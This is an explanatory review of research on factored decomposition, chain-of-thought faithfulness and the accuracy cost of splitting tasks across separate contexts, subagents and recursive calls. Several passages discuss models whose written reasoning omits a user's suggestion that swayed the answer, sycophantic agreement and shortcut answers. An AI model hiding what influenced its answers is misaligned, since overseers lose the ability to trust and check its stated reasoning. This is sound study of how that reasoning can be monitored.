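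The case against trusting the measurements is that the model hasn't become any more open about what influences it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found no reasoning that mentioned the suggestion with any of the three methods. When a suggestion did influence the answer in factored decomposition, the reasoning left it out, just as a chain of thought would. Deleting the user's suggestion before running ordinary CoT would also remove the loss of accuracy entirely, but nobody would say that this had taught the model to reason more faithfully.

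CoT decomposition, which uses the same question-and-answer format as factored decomposition but leaves the suggestion in view, lost even more accuracy than CoT. Factored decomposition therefore protects accuracy mainly by hiding the suggestion, though the instruction to defer to the subanswers may also help.

Factored decomposition still has an advantage over deleting the remark. Someone can delete a bias only if they know what it is, whereas separate contexts hide everything that the model doesn't copy into a subquestion. This works for a stray opinion, which the subquestions have no reason to mention, but less well when the source of the bias is part of the subject. If a question is about a person's conduct and the model holds a prejudice about that person's ethnic group, a subquestion that mentions the group triggers the prejudice, and one that leaves the group out may omit something the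 model needs.

An overseer can therefore reasonably count the smaller loss as an improvement in the whole procedure, since more of its answers are based on the reasoning stated in the text. But it would be a mistake to infer that the model will disclose an influence that reaches it some other way.

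## Why does answering subquestions in separate contexts change accuracy?

In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion without seeing the rest of the prompt. The missing text might have helped the model or misled it, so accuracy can rise or fall. On the 2023 questions, accuracy was 3.8 points lower than with CoT decomposition. On some other tasks, answering subquestions separately has raised accuracy.

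### What went wrong in 2023

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe three problems they noticed in the samples from factored decomposition. Each problem may have lowered accuracy, but we can't tell by how much because they don't say how often each one occurred.

The model sometimes wrote subquestions that couldn't be answered without more context. In an invented example, a question describes a sealed jar on a hot stove and asks what happens to the pressure inside. The model can answer the subquestion "What happens to the pressure in the jar?" in the same context as the original question, but a separate context doesn't mention the seal or the stove. The model can reply "Unknown" there, but its instructions leave some room for guessing. A guess may do more damage than an "Unknown", because the recomposition prompt presents every subanswer as reliable.

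When a subquestion came back unanswered, the model sometimes asked it again without adding the missing information. For example, it might send the question about the jar, get "Unknown", and send the same words in the next round. The new call has no record of the first and no extra information, so it will probably fail too.

In the researchers' own prompt, a subquestion in the worked example about prime and odd numbers mistakenly refers to the largest number in its own answer, instead of the largest in the list of primes from the previous subquestion. The example continues as if the reference were correct. This mistake may not have affected the results, but it shows how easily a subquestion can refer to the wrong answer.

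Occasionally the subanswers supported more than one choice. In the vampire question, the first three subanswers each favour a different option (never, at night, and during the full moon), and the last matches none of the options. With CoT decomposition, the model asked a similar last subquestion with the options still in its context and answered "at night". That is probably wrong too, since TruthfulQA tests for misconceptions, but it matches an option. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that the model can still choose correctly when its subanswers conflict, though ideally it would discuss which of the supported choices is right.

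### Measuring the cost of hiding the problem

These observations come from one model, and the 2023 comparison changed several things at once. In a September 2026 preprint, Bu and colleagues changed only the context given to the model. They used fixed sequences of model calls to solve maths problems. In their main sequence of four calls, the first lists the quantities in the problem and what must be found, the second writes the arithmetic expressions, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

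They ran each sequence in two versions. In the *strict* version, only the first call gets the original problem, and each later call gets only the message from the call before it. In the *full* version, every call also gets the original problem. Showing the problem again to a later call is known as *re-grounding*. The model, the steps, the instructions for each step and the limit on output length are the same in both versions. Bu and colleagues call the difference in accuracy the *decomposition tax*:

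tax = acc(full) − acc(strict).

The problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples shows how a message can lose information. Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. Suppose the first call outputs "5 apples; 2 apples; find the total". This message leaves out the words "more than Elsa", so a model given only the message would probably add 5 and 2 to get 7. If it could also read the original problem, it could get the correct answer, 12.

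Bu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems from GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, and 200 competition problems from MATH-500. The largest tax in their main comparisons was 40.5 points, for Google's gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The next table shows this result and those of the three newest models in the study. The last column is for a single CoT call with the whole problem in its context.

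| Model (MATH-500, % correct) | Strict | Full | Tax (points) | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 79.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 37.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 22.5 | 81.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 71.0 |

The tax was both large and common. With the four-call sequence, it was distinguishable from zero for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard. The remaining model had too short a context window to run with the same output limit. The three newest models had an average tax of 23.2 points, compared with 33.8 for three older ones. Newer models may handle incomplete messages better, but the tax remains. All of these models are small, and none is a leading commercial system.

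Re-grounding didn't fully restore accuracy to the level of a single call. In the comparisons where a single call beat the strict version by more than 5 points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the gap. The rest of the loss could come from dividing the work into fixed steps, or from earlier messages that later calls still couldn't see. So showing the question again may not remove all of the loss from splitting a problem up, even if hiding the question explains most of the loss in such a sequence.

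### Is the missing problem really responsible?

The full version also has longer prompts, which might change a model's behaviour whatever they contain. To check this, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo test on GSM-Hard, giving later calls a copy of the problem with all but at most one word replaced by blanks. The copy kept the layout and the number of words, and added at least 60% as many tokens as real re-grounding. Compared with the strict version, accuracy fell by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points on the three models tested, so the extra length alone did not improve it.

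They ran no placebo on MATH-500, where the largest tax occurred. They also acknowledge that they didn't give the strict version the same number of tokens to use on something useful, such as a second attempt. The difference in tokens was modest in most comparisons, and the full version used a median of 1.17 times as many as the strict version.

Showing the models part of the problem helped much less than showing them all of it. With half of the words visible, they recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and with three-quarters visible, they recovered between 15% and 40%. This makes sense for maths, where one missing condition can make a problem unsolvable. It suggests that an overseer who reveals half of a question would get much less than half of the benefit, although carefully choosing which facts to reveal might work better than blanking out words.

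### What the message leaves out

The tax depends heavily on what the model puts in its messages. Bu and colleagues varied one instruction in a three-call sequence. The instruction told the model to pass on either the numerical quantities and the question, or these plus "every relationship stated between them", and to write them as either a list or ordinary prose. The table shows the tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

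| What the message should contain | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Asking for the relationships between quantities reduced the tax with a list from 36.5 points to 7.0. It lowered the tax for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. For gemma-3-12B, compared with prose that includes the relationships, using a list added 2.5 points to the tax and leaving out the relationships added 7.0, but doing both added 32.0. Perhaps this is because it is hard to restate a problem in prose without saying how its quantities are related, but easy to do so in a list.

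The accuracy lost by hiding the problem also depends on other wording. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-call sequence, the loss for a list without relationships fell by 11.5 to 35.0 points in the seven models that had shown a loss. In a four-call sequence, however, the same kind of change raised gemma-3-12B's loss from 35.5 to 45.0 points. A single figure for this loss would therefore be misleading.

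The 2023 prompt for factored decomposition includes an instruction to write self-contained subquestions, which is meant to prevent the same kind of loss. If the model had always followed it, hiding the question would probably have reduced accuracy less.

### Which step needs to see the problem again?

Bu and colleagues tested which call should see the original problem again if only one later call can. An early call seems the natural choice because everything after it depends on its output. In their test sequence, one message in the middle contained no relationships, and they showed the original problem again to either the call that produced this message or the call that received it.

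Re-grounding the reader worked better than re-grounding the writer for all seven models on both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the reader recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points that re-grounding every call recovered, while re-grounding the writer lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Re-grounding gave the writer more information, but it was still instructed to leave out the relationships. It is less clear why re-grounding the writer lowered MATH-500 accuracy below that of the strict version for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7.0 points.

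Bu and colleagues also tried to predict which calls would need to see the problem. They expected a call to be less accurate without it if the call could only write down expressions, but not if it could reason step by step. They recorded their predictions before testing them on new sequences, where the rule failed. For gemma-3-12B, re-grounding the call that reasoned to a solution added 46.0 points, while re-grounding a call that only wrote expressions added 9.0. In another sequence, re-grounding a call that only formatted the answer added 14.0 points for two models. Bu and colleagues therefore recommend re-grounding one step at a time to see where it helps.

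### How far does this apply to factored decomposition?

The 40.5 points don't measure what factored decomposition loses. In the strict sequences, only the first call includes the problem, so the model can't recover anything that a message leaves out. In factored decomposition, the model gets the question every time it updates its list of subquestions, and again at recomposition. It can therefore add a subquestion to fill a gap, although in 2023 it sometimes just repeated itself.

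At recomposition, the model also has all the subanswers, whereas each call in a strict sequence has only the latest message. The tax therefore includes the effects of losing both the earlier messages and the problem, and Bu and colleagues don't separate the two.

They also tried MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but had to exclude it because the messages left out the answer options. The last call couldn't name the letter of an option it hadn't received, and the researchers could read an answer in only 29.5% of its outputs. Recomposition avoids this problem because it is in effect a re-grounded last step, which may be one reason factored decomposition lost only a few points in 2023.

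The kind of task probably also matters. Many subquestions in the 2023 study ask for a fact, such as when a band was formed, which the model can recall without knowing why the user wants it. Outside maths, Bu and colleagues' only clean comparisons come from a word task called LastLetter. They ran it on six models, but only two gave results they could compare with MATH-500. The tax was lower on LastLetter in all four comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B with one sequence, for example, it was 7.5 points on LastLetter and 27.0 on MATH-500.

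### What re-grounding might do to faithfulness

The obvious way to apply re-grounding to factored decomposition is to show the original question to every call that answers a subquestion. The model would then draw each subanswer from p(aᵢ | z, qᵢ) instead of p(aᵢ | qᵢ), where z is the entire original prompt. But if the user has written "I think the answer is No", z includes that remark, so it could influence every subanswer directly, without the model having to copy it into a subquestion.

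In 2023, factored decomposition seems to have reduced the effect of a wrong suggestion mainly by hiding it from the calls that answer subquestions, so re-grounding could undo much of that benefit. Those calls still wouldn't see each other's subanswers, though, so accuracy might fall less than it did with CoT decomposition.

Re-grounding could also make it easier for the model to answer without using its earlier steps. In the full version, gemma-4-12B solved 82.0% of the MATH-500 problems, close to the 86.5% it solved in a single call. It might have combined the messages with the original problem, or it might have solved the problem from scratch in a later call. Accuracy alone can't show which happened, and if the model started from scratch, the written steps wouldn't explain its answer.

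Bu and colleagues measured accuracy but not faithfulness. They didn't plant mistakes in the messages, remove messages or add misleading suggestions, so their study doesn't show how much of the faithfulness gain would remain after re-grounding.

### When the model would repeat its own mistake

In some tasks, the model's own earlier answer is the most harmful thing in the context. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a model drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the draft's facts, answered them and then revised the draft. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly said Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

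The researchers used Meta's Llama 65B to compare several ways of answering the checking questions. In the *joint* version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one context that included the draft. In the *two-step* version, it answered all the questions together without seeing the draft. In the *factored* version, whose name they took from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, it answered each question in its own context, also without the draft.

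| Task and measure | No checking | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace (% of listed items correct) | 17 | 29 | 36 | 32 |
| Wikipedia categories (% of listed items correct) | 12 | 15 | 21 | 22 |
| Biographies (factual accuracy score) | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft from the model improved both kinds of list. Separating the checking questions from one another made no consistent difference, and the gap between 36% and 32% could be chance, since each list task had only about 55 questions. On these tasks, the improvement seems to come mainly from hiding the draft, which supports the researchers' view that models tend to repeat errors in their context.

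Without checking, only about 17% of the people Llama listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. This gap overstates the benefit of a separate context, because saying where a particular person was born is easier than thinking of people born in a particular city. Factored checking also made the lists much shorter, cutting the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.79 but also the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

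A separate context still contains any error that the question repeats. On the Wikipedia categories, yes/no questions that contained the claim led to lists that were 19% correct, compared with 22% for open questions. In the researchers' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. Factored decomposition has the same weakness if a subquestion includes the user's suggestion.

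Dhuliawala and colleagues got their best biographies by adding a later step in which the model saw the draft again and checked it for inconsistencies with its answers to the checking questions. This raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4. So seeing the draft was harmful while the model answered the questions, but the model needed it afterwards to find the inconsistencies.

### Checking claims one at a time

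Separate contexts can also help when the model checks something it didn't write. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, had models look for unsupported claims in summaries. (Stuhlmüller also presented the factored cognition hypothesis.) Their method splits a summary into claims and checks each one in a separate call, with the source document in view. It then multiplies the probabilities that the claims are correct:

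P(summary) = P(claim₁) × P(claim₂) × … × P(claimₙ).

This assumes the claims are independent, which is a simplification, but a reader can usually check one claim against a document without knowing the others.

They tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that includes summaries with subtle errors. The table gives the percentage of summaries that each model classified correctly.

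| Model | CoT | Claim by claim in one prompt | Each claim in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 61.2 | 63.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4 | 75.5 | – | 76.2 |

The most useful comparison is between 63.3% and 71.2%, because ChatGPT wrote out the claims and checked each of them in both cases. Doing this in a single context scored only 2.1 points above the 61.2% reported by the benchmark's creators, whose set-up may have differed in other ways. Checking each claim in its own context added another 7.9 points, far more than chance would explain in a sample of this size.

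GPT-4 gained only 0.7 points over CoT, which is less than one standard error by the unpaired formula. It may already have been able to keep the claims apart in a single context. The scoring may also partly explain the small gain, because George and Stuhlmüller had ChatGPT reason step by step about each claim before saying yes or no, but used the probability of the word "Yes" for GPT-4.

GPT-4 did benefit from separate checks when it revised its own work. George and Stuhlmüller had it summarise the abstracts of eight papers at a time. When they asked it to find and correct the false claims in its summary, the average number of detected errors rose from 1.55 to 2.13. When it criticised each sentence separately before revising, the number fell from 1.26 to 0.69. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark results because the paper doesn't explain why the starting figures differ, and the researchers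 counted errors with the same claim-by-claim method.

### Solving a task alone or beside other material

Two studies from 2026 suggest another reason separate contexts might help. Models often reason less about a task when the context also contains other material, even if nothing in the context is false.

In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) picked tasks that a model had solved three times out of three when given each one alone. They then put several of these tasks in one prompt, and also ran them alone again as a baseline. Even Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when it had to answer ten difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond at once. The smaller open models generally lost more.

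The amount of reasoning per task shrank in a regular way. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a task when the prompt contains k tasks, then roughly

T(k) / T(1) = kᵐ,

where the median value of m was −0.54. With ten tasks, each would get about 29% of the reasoning it would have received alone. Models made similar proportional cuts to easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks usually had reasoning to spare, so the losses fell mainly on tasks that needed long reasoning. The researchers didn't find the same substantial loss on StrategyQA or on a set of one-word factual questions, which need little reasoning.

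*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on the same problems in four settings: alone, alongside a second problem, after a long passage of Shakespeare, and after an exchange about another problem. The next table gives the models' average accuracy on Olympiad maths problems and GPQA-Diamond.

| Setting (% correct) | Olympiad maths | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 75.7 | 83.7 |
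| Beside a second problem | 62.2 | 77.5 |
| After Shakespeare | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| After another exchange | 72.5 | 79.3 |

Adding a second problem lowered every model's accuracy on Olympiad maths by 10 to 20 points. But shorter reasoning didn't always lower accuracy much. When an earlier exchange came before the question, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA-Diamond, and its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

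Most of the missing reasoning seems to be checking. With the Shakespeare passage in its context, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12% shorter up to its first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it. In another test, Rodionov and colleagues cut off the last part of some reasoning and let the model continue. The model stopped reasoning soon afterwards 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the context, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning so far was the same in both cases, so the irrelevant text itself made the model more likely to stop.

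The researchers then asked models to check their work again. Gemma 4 31B reached 68.3% on Olympiad maths with the Shakespeare passage still in its context, and 71.8% without it. The passage therefore made the checking less effective as well as less frequent.

In both studies, each problem contained all the information a model needed to solve it. The results suggest that if factored decomposition produces a hard but self-contained subquestion, the model may answer it more carefully in a separate context. They don't show that splitting a single problem into parts would help.

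### Which tasks lose and which gain?

Answering subquestions separately is most likely to lower accuracy when a step depends on details that are hard to fit into a subquestion. "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" needs no context beyond the name, but the conditions of a maths problem, the exact options in a multiple-choice question and a user's background are easier to lose. Hiding the source document from the claim checks would presumably have made them useless, because there would have been nothing to check the claims against.

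Even if a subquestion contains all the information needed to answer it, answering it in a separate context can raise accuracy only if the shared context would have done harm. The shared context might contain an earlier mistake, a misleading remark, or other work that makes the model cut its reasoning short. Shortened reasoning apparently does little harm on StrategyQA questions, so separate contexts may have had little to improve there in 2023. Factored decomposition scored 5.0 points below CoT decomposition on StrategyQA, its largest deficit on any of the four tasks, though the differences between tasks could be due to chance.

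Answering subquestions separately can therefore lower or raise accuracy on the same set of questions, depending on what else is in the prompt. Factored decomposition was less accurate than CoT decomposition on the ordinary versions of the 2023 questions, but more accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer.

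## Does the trade-off persist with stronger models?

With newer models, splitting a question across separate contexts still tends to lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score nearly four percentage points lower when they answer subquestions in separate calls than when they answer the same subquestions in one call. That is close to the 3.8-point loss measured in 2023, though other models vary a lot. We found no rerun of the 2023 faithfulness tests on a 2025 or 2026 model, so we can't say whether separating the contexts still makes the reasoning more faithful.

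### The same subquestions, together and apart

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the accuracy comparison. It tested nine models on 1,433 *multi-hop* questions, which each take several facts to answer, from six benchmarks. The models had to answer from memory, without documents or a search engine.

Every question came with a fixed plan of subquestions, which a language model had drafted and the researchers had checked by hand. For "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?", the plan asks for the founding members, then for their capitals, then for the northernmost of those. The researchers compared three ways of answering:

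- **Direct:** the model gets only the question and answers it without writing out any steps.
- **One call:** the model also gets the whole plan and answers all the subquestions in a single reply.
- **Isolated calls:** the model gets one subquestion at a time, each in a new context. The program fills in earlier answers where the plan refers to them, but the model never sees the original question or the other steps.

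The second is similar to CoT decomposition and the third to factored decomposition. The main differences are that the model doesn't write its own subquestions and that the isolated version has no recomposition step. The answer to the last subquestion is the final answer.

Madhwal and colleagues report each benchmark separately. The table shows unweighted averages of their six figures for each model, with differences calculated before rounding.

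| Model (average % correct) | Direct | One call | Isolated calls | Isolated minus one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 69.0 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.0 | 67.3 | −3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | 62.0 | 61.7 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2 | 51.7 | 51.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1 | 43.1 | 44.2 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.3 | 36.2 | 33.7 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | 31.7 | 35.1 | +3.4 |
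| Qwen3 8B | 16.9 | 26.8 | 24.1 | −2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.8 | 31.9 | 27.2 | −4.6 |

The six smaller models gain about 10 to 12 points from having the plan in one call, while the three strongest gain almost nothing or lose a little. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned to break a question down without being shown how.

All three of the strongest models scored 3.1 to 3.7 points lower in isolated calls than when they answered directly, whereas in 2023 factored decomposition scored 2.1 points higher than few-shot prompting. But a "direct" answer may now involve reasoning. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it probably did some hidden reasoning before it replied. Its direct score may therefore be closer to a CoT score, and there is no separate CoT condition to compare it with.

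The losses also differ a lot between benchmarks. The next table shows accuracy with isolated calls minus accuracy with one call, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | −0.8 | −0.1 | +4.9 |
| Mintaka | −4.7 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| HotpotQA | −1.8 | −4.2 | −2.7 |
| CRAG | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| FRAMES | −6.2 | −7.1 | 0.0 |
| MuSiQue | −8.2 | −7.0 | −1.8 |

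GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy on all six datasets, with the largest losses on FRAMES and MuSiQue. If we treat the 1,433 questions as one sample and use the unpaired formula, the average difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both models' losses are a little over two standard errors from zero. A paired analysis would probably give a smaller standard error.

### Why the match with 2023 may be a coincidence

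The close agreement between the losses of 3.9, 3.7 and 3.8 points could be chance, because the 2023 figure has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 6.8 points and the new ones are nearly as uncertain. Across all nine models, the average loss is only about 1.5 points, and the weakest group includes both the largest loss (Mistral 7B) and the largest gain (Llama 3.1 8B). There is no steady trend from weak models to strong ones that would predict a four-point loss in the strongest.

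One difference between the two procedures should also reduce the loss, and another should increase it. Some subquestions in 2023 made no sense on their own, and having a person check the plan should prevent much of that. But the 2023 model could use recomposition to repair a mismatch between its subanswers and the user's question, which the isolated calls of 2026 don't allow.

In the European Union example, the question asks for a country, but the last subquestion in the published plan asks for the northernmost *city*. A model given only this subquestion will name a city, even if all its facts are right. If it also had the original question, it could name the country instead. This is only one example, and a lenient judge might accept the city, but a model answering in a separate context can't correct this kind of mistake.

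The prompts for the one-call version also include a few worked examples from each benchmark. Madhwal and colleagues don't describe any for the isolated calls, so the examples could explain part of the difference.

Dividing up the work can lower accuracy by about four points even when the question isn't hidden. Besides the parallel arrangement described earlier, Tran and Kiela tested a sequence in which a planner splits the question into steps, one worker handles each step, and a last call gives the answer. Every worker sees the original question, the full plan and the earlier outputs. With limits of 1,000 to 10,000 reasoning tokens, a single context averaged 41.8% to 42.7% across four models and two benchmarks, while the sequence averaged 37.9% to 38.9%. The difference was between 3.2 and 4.1 points at every limit.

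### Right answers that don't survive the steps

Some of the correct answers lost with isolated calls may have been poorly supported. Madhwal and colleagues found cases where a model answered a question correctly but couldn't supply the facts that the answer should have depended on. They suspect that the model took a shortcut, for example by associating the wording of the question with the right name. The model can't take that shortcut in isolated calls because it never sees the question's wording. Its answer goes from right to wrong because it now depends on the steps.

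Their figures give a rough estimate of how often GPT-5.1 failed to reproduce a correct direct answer when it worked through the plan. On MuSiQue, its correct direct answers agreed with its isolated-call answers 3.2 times as often as they disagreed, so just under a quarter (1/4.2) were not reproduced. On Mintaka, the ratio was 27.7, so only about 3.5% were not reproduced. Not all of these answers were shortcuts, since a vague subquestion or an unlucky guess along the way would have the same effect.

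The Mintaka figures also show a problem with the scoring. On about 3.0% of the questions, GPT-5.1's direct answer was correct but disagreed with its isolated answer. An answer that agrees with a correct one should also be correct, so isolated calls should have lowered accuracy by at most 3.0 points. They lowered it by 4.0, so the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (also one of the nine models tested), must sometimes have been inconsistent. Errors in judging can evidently shift these results by about a point.

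Madhwal and colleagues have a model answer "I don't know" whenever its direct and decomposed answers disagree. For GPT-5.1 with isolated calls, this rule identified wrong direct answers with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.77, depending on the benchmark. Asking the model whether it was sure gave 0.61 to 0.74 and did better only on CRAG. The rule used nearly six times as many tokens as a direct answer. It also can't supply the right answer, because the direct and one-call answers were both wrong in about two-thirds of the disagreements the researchers examined in the strongest models.

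But agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a model may reach the same answer by a shortcut in one prompt and by the steps in another. Madhwal and colleagues didn't plant mistakes, cut the reasoning short or add a misleading suggestion, so their study covers only the accuracy side of the trade-off. They also tested only factual recall, which should suit isolated calls better than maths problems do. Bu and colleagues found much larger losses on maths problems in 2026 open-weight models. The accuracy result may also be out of date, since there are already newer models than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5.

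### Should a stronger model lose less?

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect that splitting a task will never help an ideal model. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single context, and M the messages that the model passes between separate contexts. Because the model writes M using only C, the messages can't contain any information about the answer that C lacks. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another,

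I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

By the data processing inequality, a model that used its context perfectly could always do at least as well with C as with M, because it could write the messages to itself and then answer from them.

The inequality allows for no loss, though, if the messages keep everything relevant to the answer. A stronger model may therefore lose less by writing subquestions that include conditions a weaker model leaves out. Madhwal and colleagues gave every model the same subquestions, so their results can't show whether this happens. GPT-5.1 lost 3.9 points with those subquestions, and might have lost less, or more, if it had written its own.

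Real models also don't make perfect use of their context. Tran and Kiela point out that if a model handles a long or confusing context badly, a short message may help it more than the full text, even though the message contains less information. Stronger models can improve both at writing messages and at handling long contexts, so the theory doesn't determine which way the gap should move. When Tran and Kiela tested a series of Gemini models without a limit on reasoning tokens, newer versions improved with both arrangements, and a single context still usually did slightly better.

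### Longer tasks and subagents

By 2026, developers were using separate contexts mostly for tasks much longer than answering a quiz question. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands or searching the web. It may hand part of the work to a *subagent*, another instance of the model with a fresh context. Subagents resemble the answering calls of factored decomposition, but developers use them to keep the main context short and uncluttered, not to make reasoning more faithful.

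*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with three existing methods of delegating work and one of its own, SAIGE. The table shows their scores with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model.

| Benchmark (score) | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a code repository | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
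| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

Delegation lowered scores on both kinds of coding task and mostly raised them on the other two. Results were much the same with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the other model tested, except that SAIGE scored half a point higher than the single agent at writing a code repository.

Yuan and colleagues explain this by how the steps of a task depend on one another. They say that step t depends on an earlier step i if forgetting step i would make the agent's next action noticeably worse:

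Q(action | history without step i) < Q(action | history) − δ.

Here Q is the expected result of taking the action, and δ is a threshold. If we draw a line between every pair of steps linked in this way, some lines will be the only connection between two parts of the task. Yuan and colleagues call these lines *bridge edges* and argue that an agent should delegate there.

Each step of the 2023 basketball question needs only the answer before it. If the last step also depended on a detail from the first, a fresh context with only the latest answer would lack that detail. Code tends to have this kind of dependency, because a change in one file can depend on decisions made in many others.

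This explanation fits the scores, but the researchers arrived at it partly by examining the agents' work afterwards. They also didn't measure Q. They labelled the bridges in the everyday tasks by judging which steps depended on which, and found an average of 2.82 per task.

A variant of SAIGE gives more direct evidence that missing information hurts performance. Subagents can normally look up earlier results when they need them. Without this ability, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.2. The score also depended on how many agents were allowed. It was highest with a limit of four and fell to 64.0 with six.

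### Recursive calls on very long inputs

Separate contexts have a clearer advantage when the input is too long for a model to read well in one go. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the program stores the user's prompt as a variable. The main model writes code to search the prompt, cut it into pieces and call a language model on any piece, instead of reading it directly. The next table shows results for GPT-5 as the main model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering those calls.

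| Task (score) | GPT-5 reading the whole input | Code, no additional calls | Code and additional calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The first column exaggerates the benefit of recursion, because the 1,000 documents and some of the code repositories don't fit in GPT-5's context window. The fairer comparison is between the last two columns, where the model can reach the whole input through code in both cases. Additional calls raised the score by 3 to 4 points on the first two tasks and by 14 to 20 on the other two, which require the model to judge a large number of separate entries. (There were only 50 counting tasks and 20 pairing tasks, so these gains are imprecise.)

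The gain doesn't hold for every model and task. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, extra calls lowered the score on code repositories from 66.0 to 56.0, barely changed the score on the research questions, and raised the counting score from 43.5 to 48.0. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that models made redundant calls, broke the required output format and took far longer.

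The counting task illustrates when to expect a gain. Each entry can be labelled on its own, like the claims in a summary, so a separate call loses little by not seeing the rest. In a single context, the other 131,000 tokens mostly make each entry harder to label.

These studies of subagents and recursive calls measure accuracy and cost, and none of them tests faithfulness. The closest is an experiment that Tran and Kiela designed to test robustness. They had Qwen3-30B write its reasoning, damaged the text, and then had it answer. The single context was more accurate than the sequence of workers when they replaced 30% of the words but less accurate when they replaced 70%, so the damage had reduced the single context's accuracy more.

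If read as a faithfulness test, this would suggest that the model relied on its reasoning *more* in a single context, which is the opposite of the 2023 result. But the setup was also different, because each worker could read the original question and the earlier outputs, so it had other ways to recover. The result is still a reason not to assume that splitting a task among agents makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning.

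Some systems also keep less of the reasoning than a chain of thought would. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), each call runs in an isolated context and returns only its answer, and the program discards the reasoning. This keeps the main context short, but an overseer would need a separate log of each call to check how the model reached its subanswers.

### Do reasoning models admit what influenced them?

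Without a rerun of the faithfulness tests, the best available evidence covers only CoT. The 2023 gain in faithfulness was the difference between the scores for decomposition and ordinary CoT, so it would shrink if ordinary CoT had become more faithful and decomposition had stayed the same.

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found no reasoning that mentioned the user's suggestion. Many reasoning models now often mention such suggestions. *Lie to Me* gave 12 open-weight models hints that pointed to a wrong answer and measured how often each model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests with the same kinds of hint had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. For hints designed to elicit sycophancy, the overall rate in *Lie to Me* was 53.9%.

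The exact rates depend on the classification method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and they agreed especially poorly on cases with hints from users. But even the lowest rates are well above zero.

The models were still easy to influence, as the 10,276 cases make up about 29% of all runs with a hint. Using separate contexts to hide a wrong suggestion could therefore still protect accuracy, but less of that benefit would count as improved faithfulness, because CoT would often have revealed the influence anyway.

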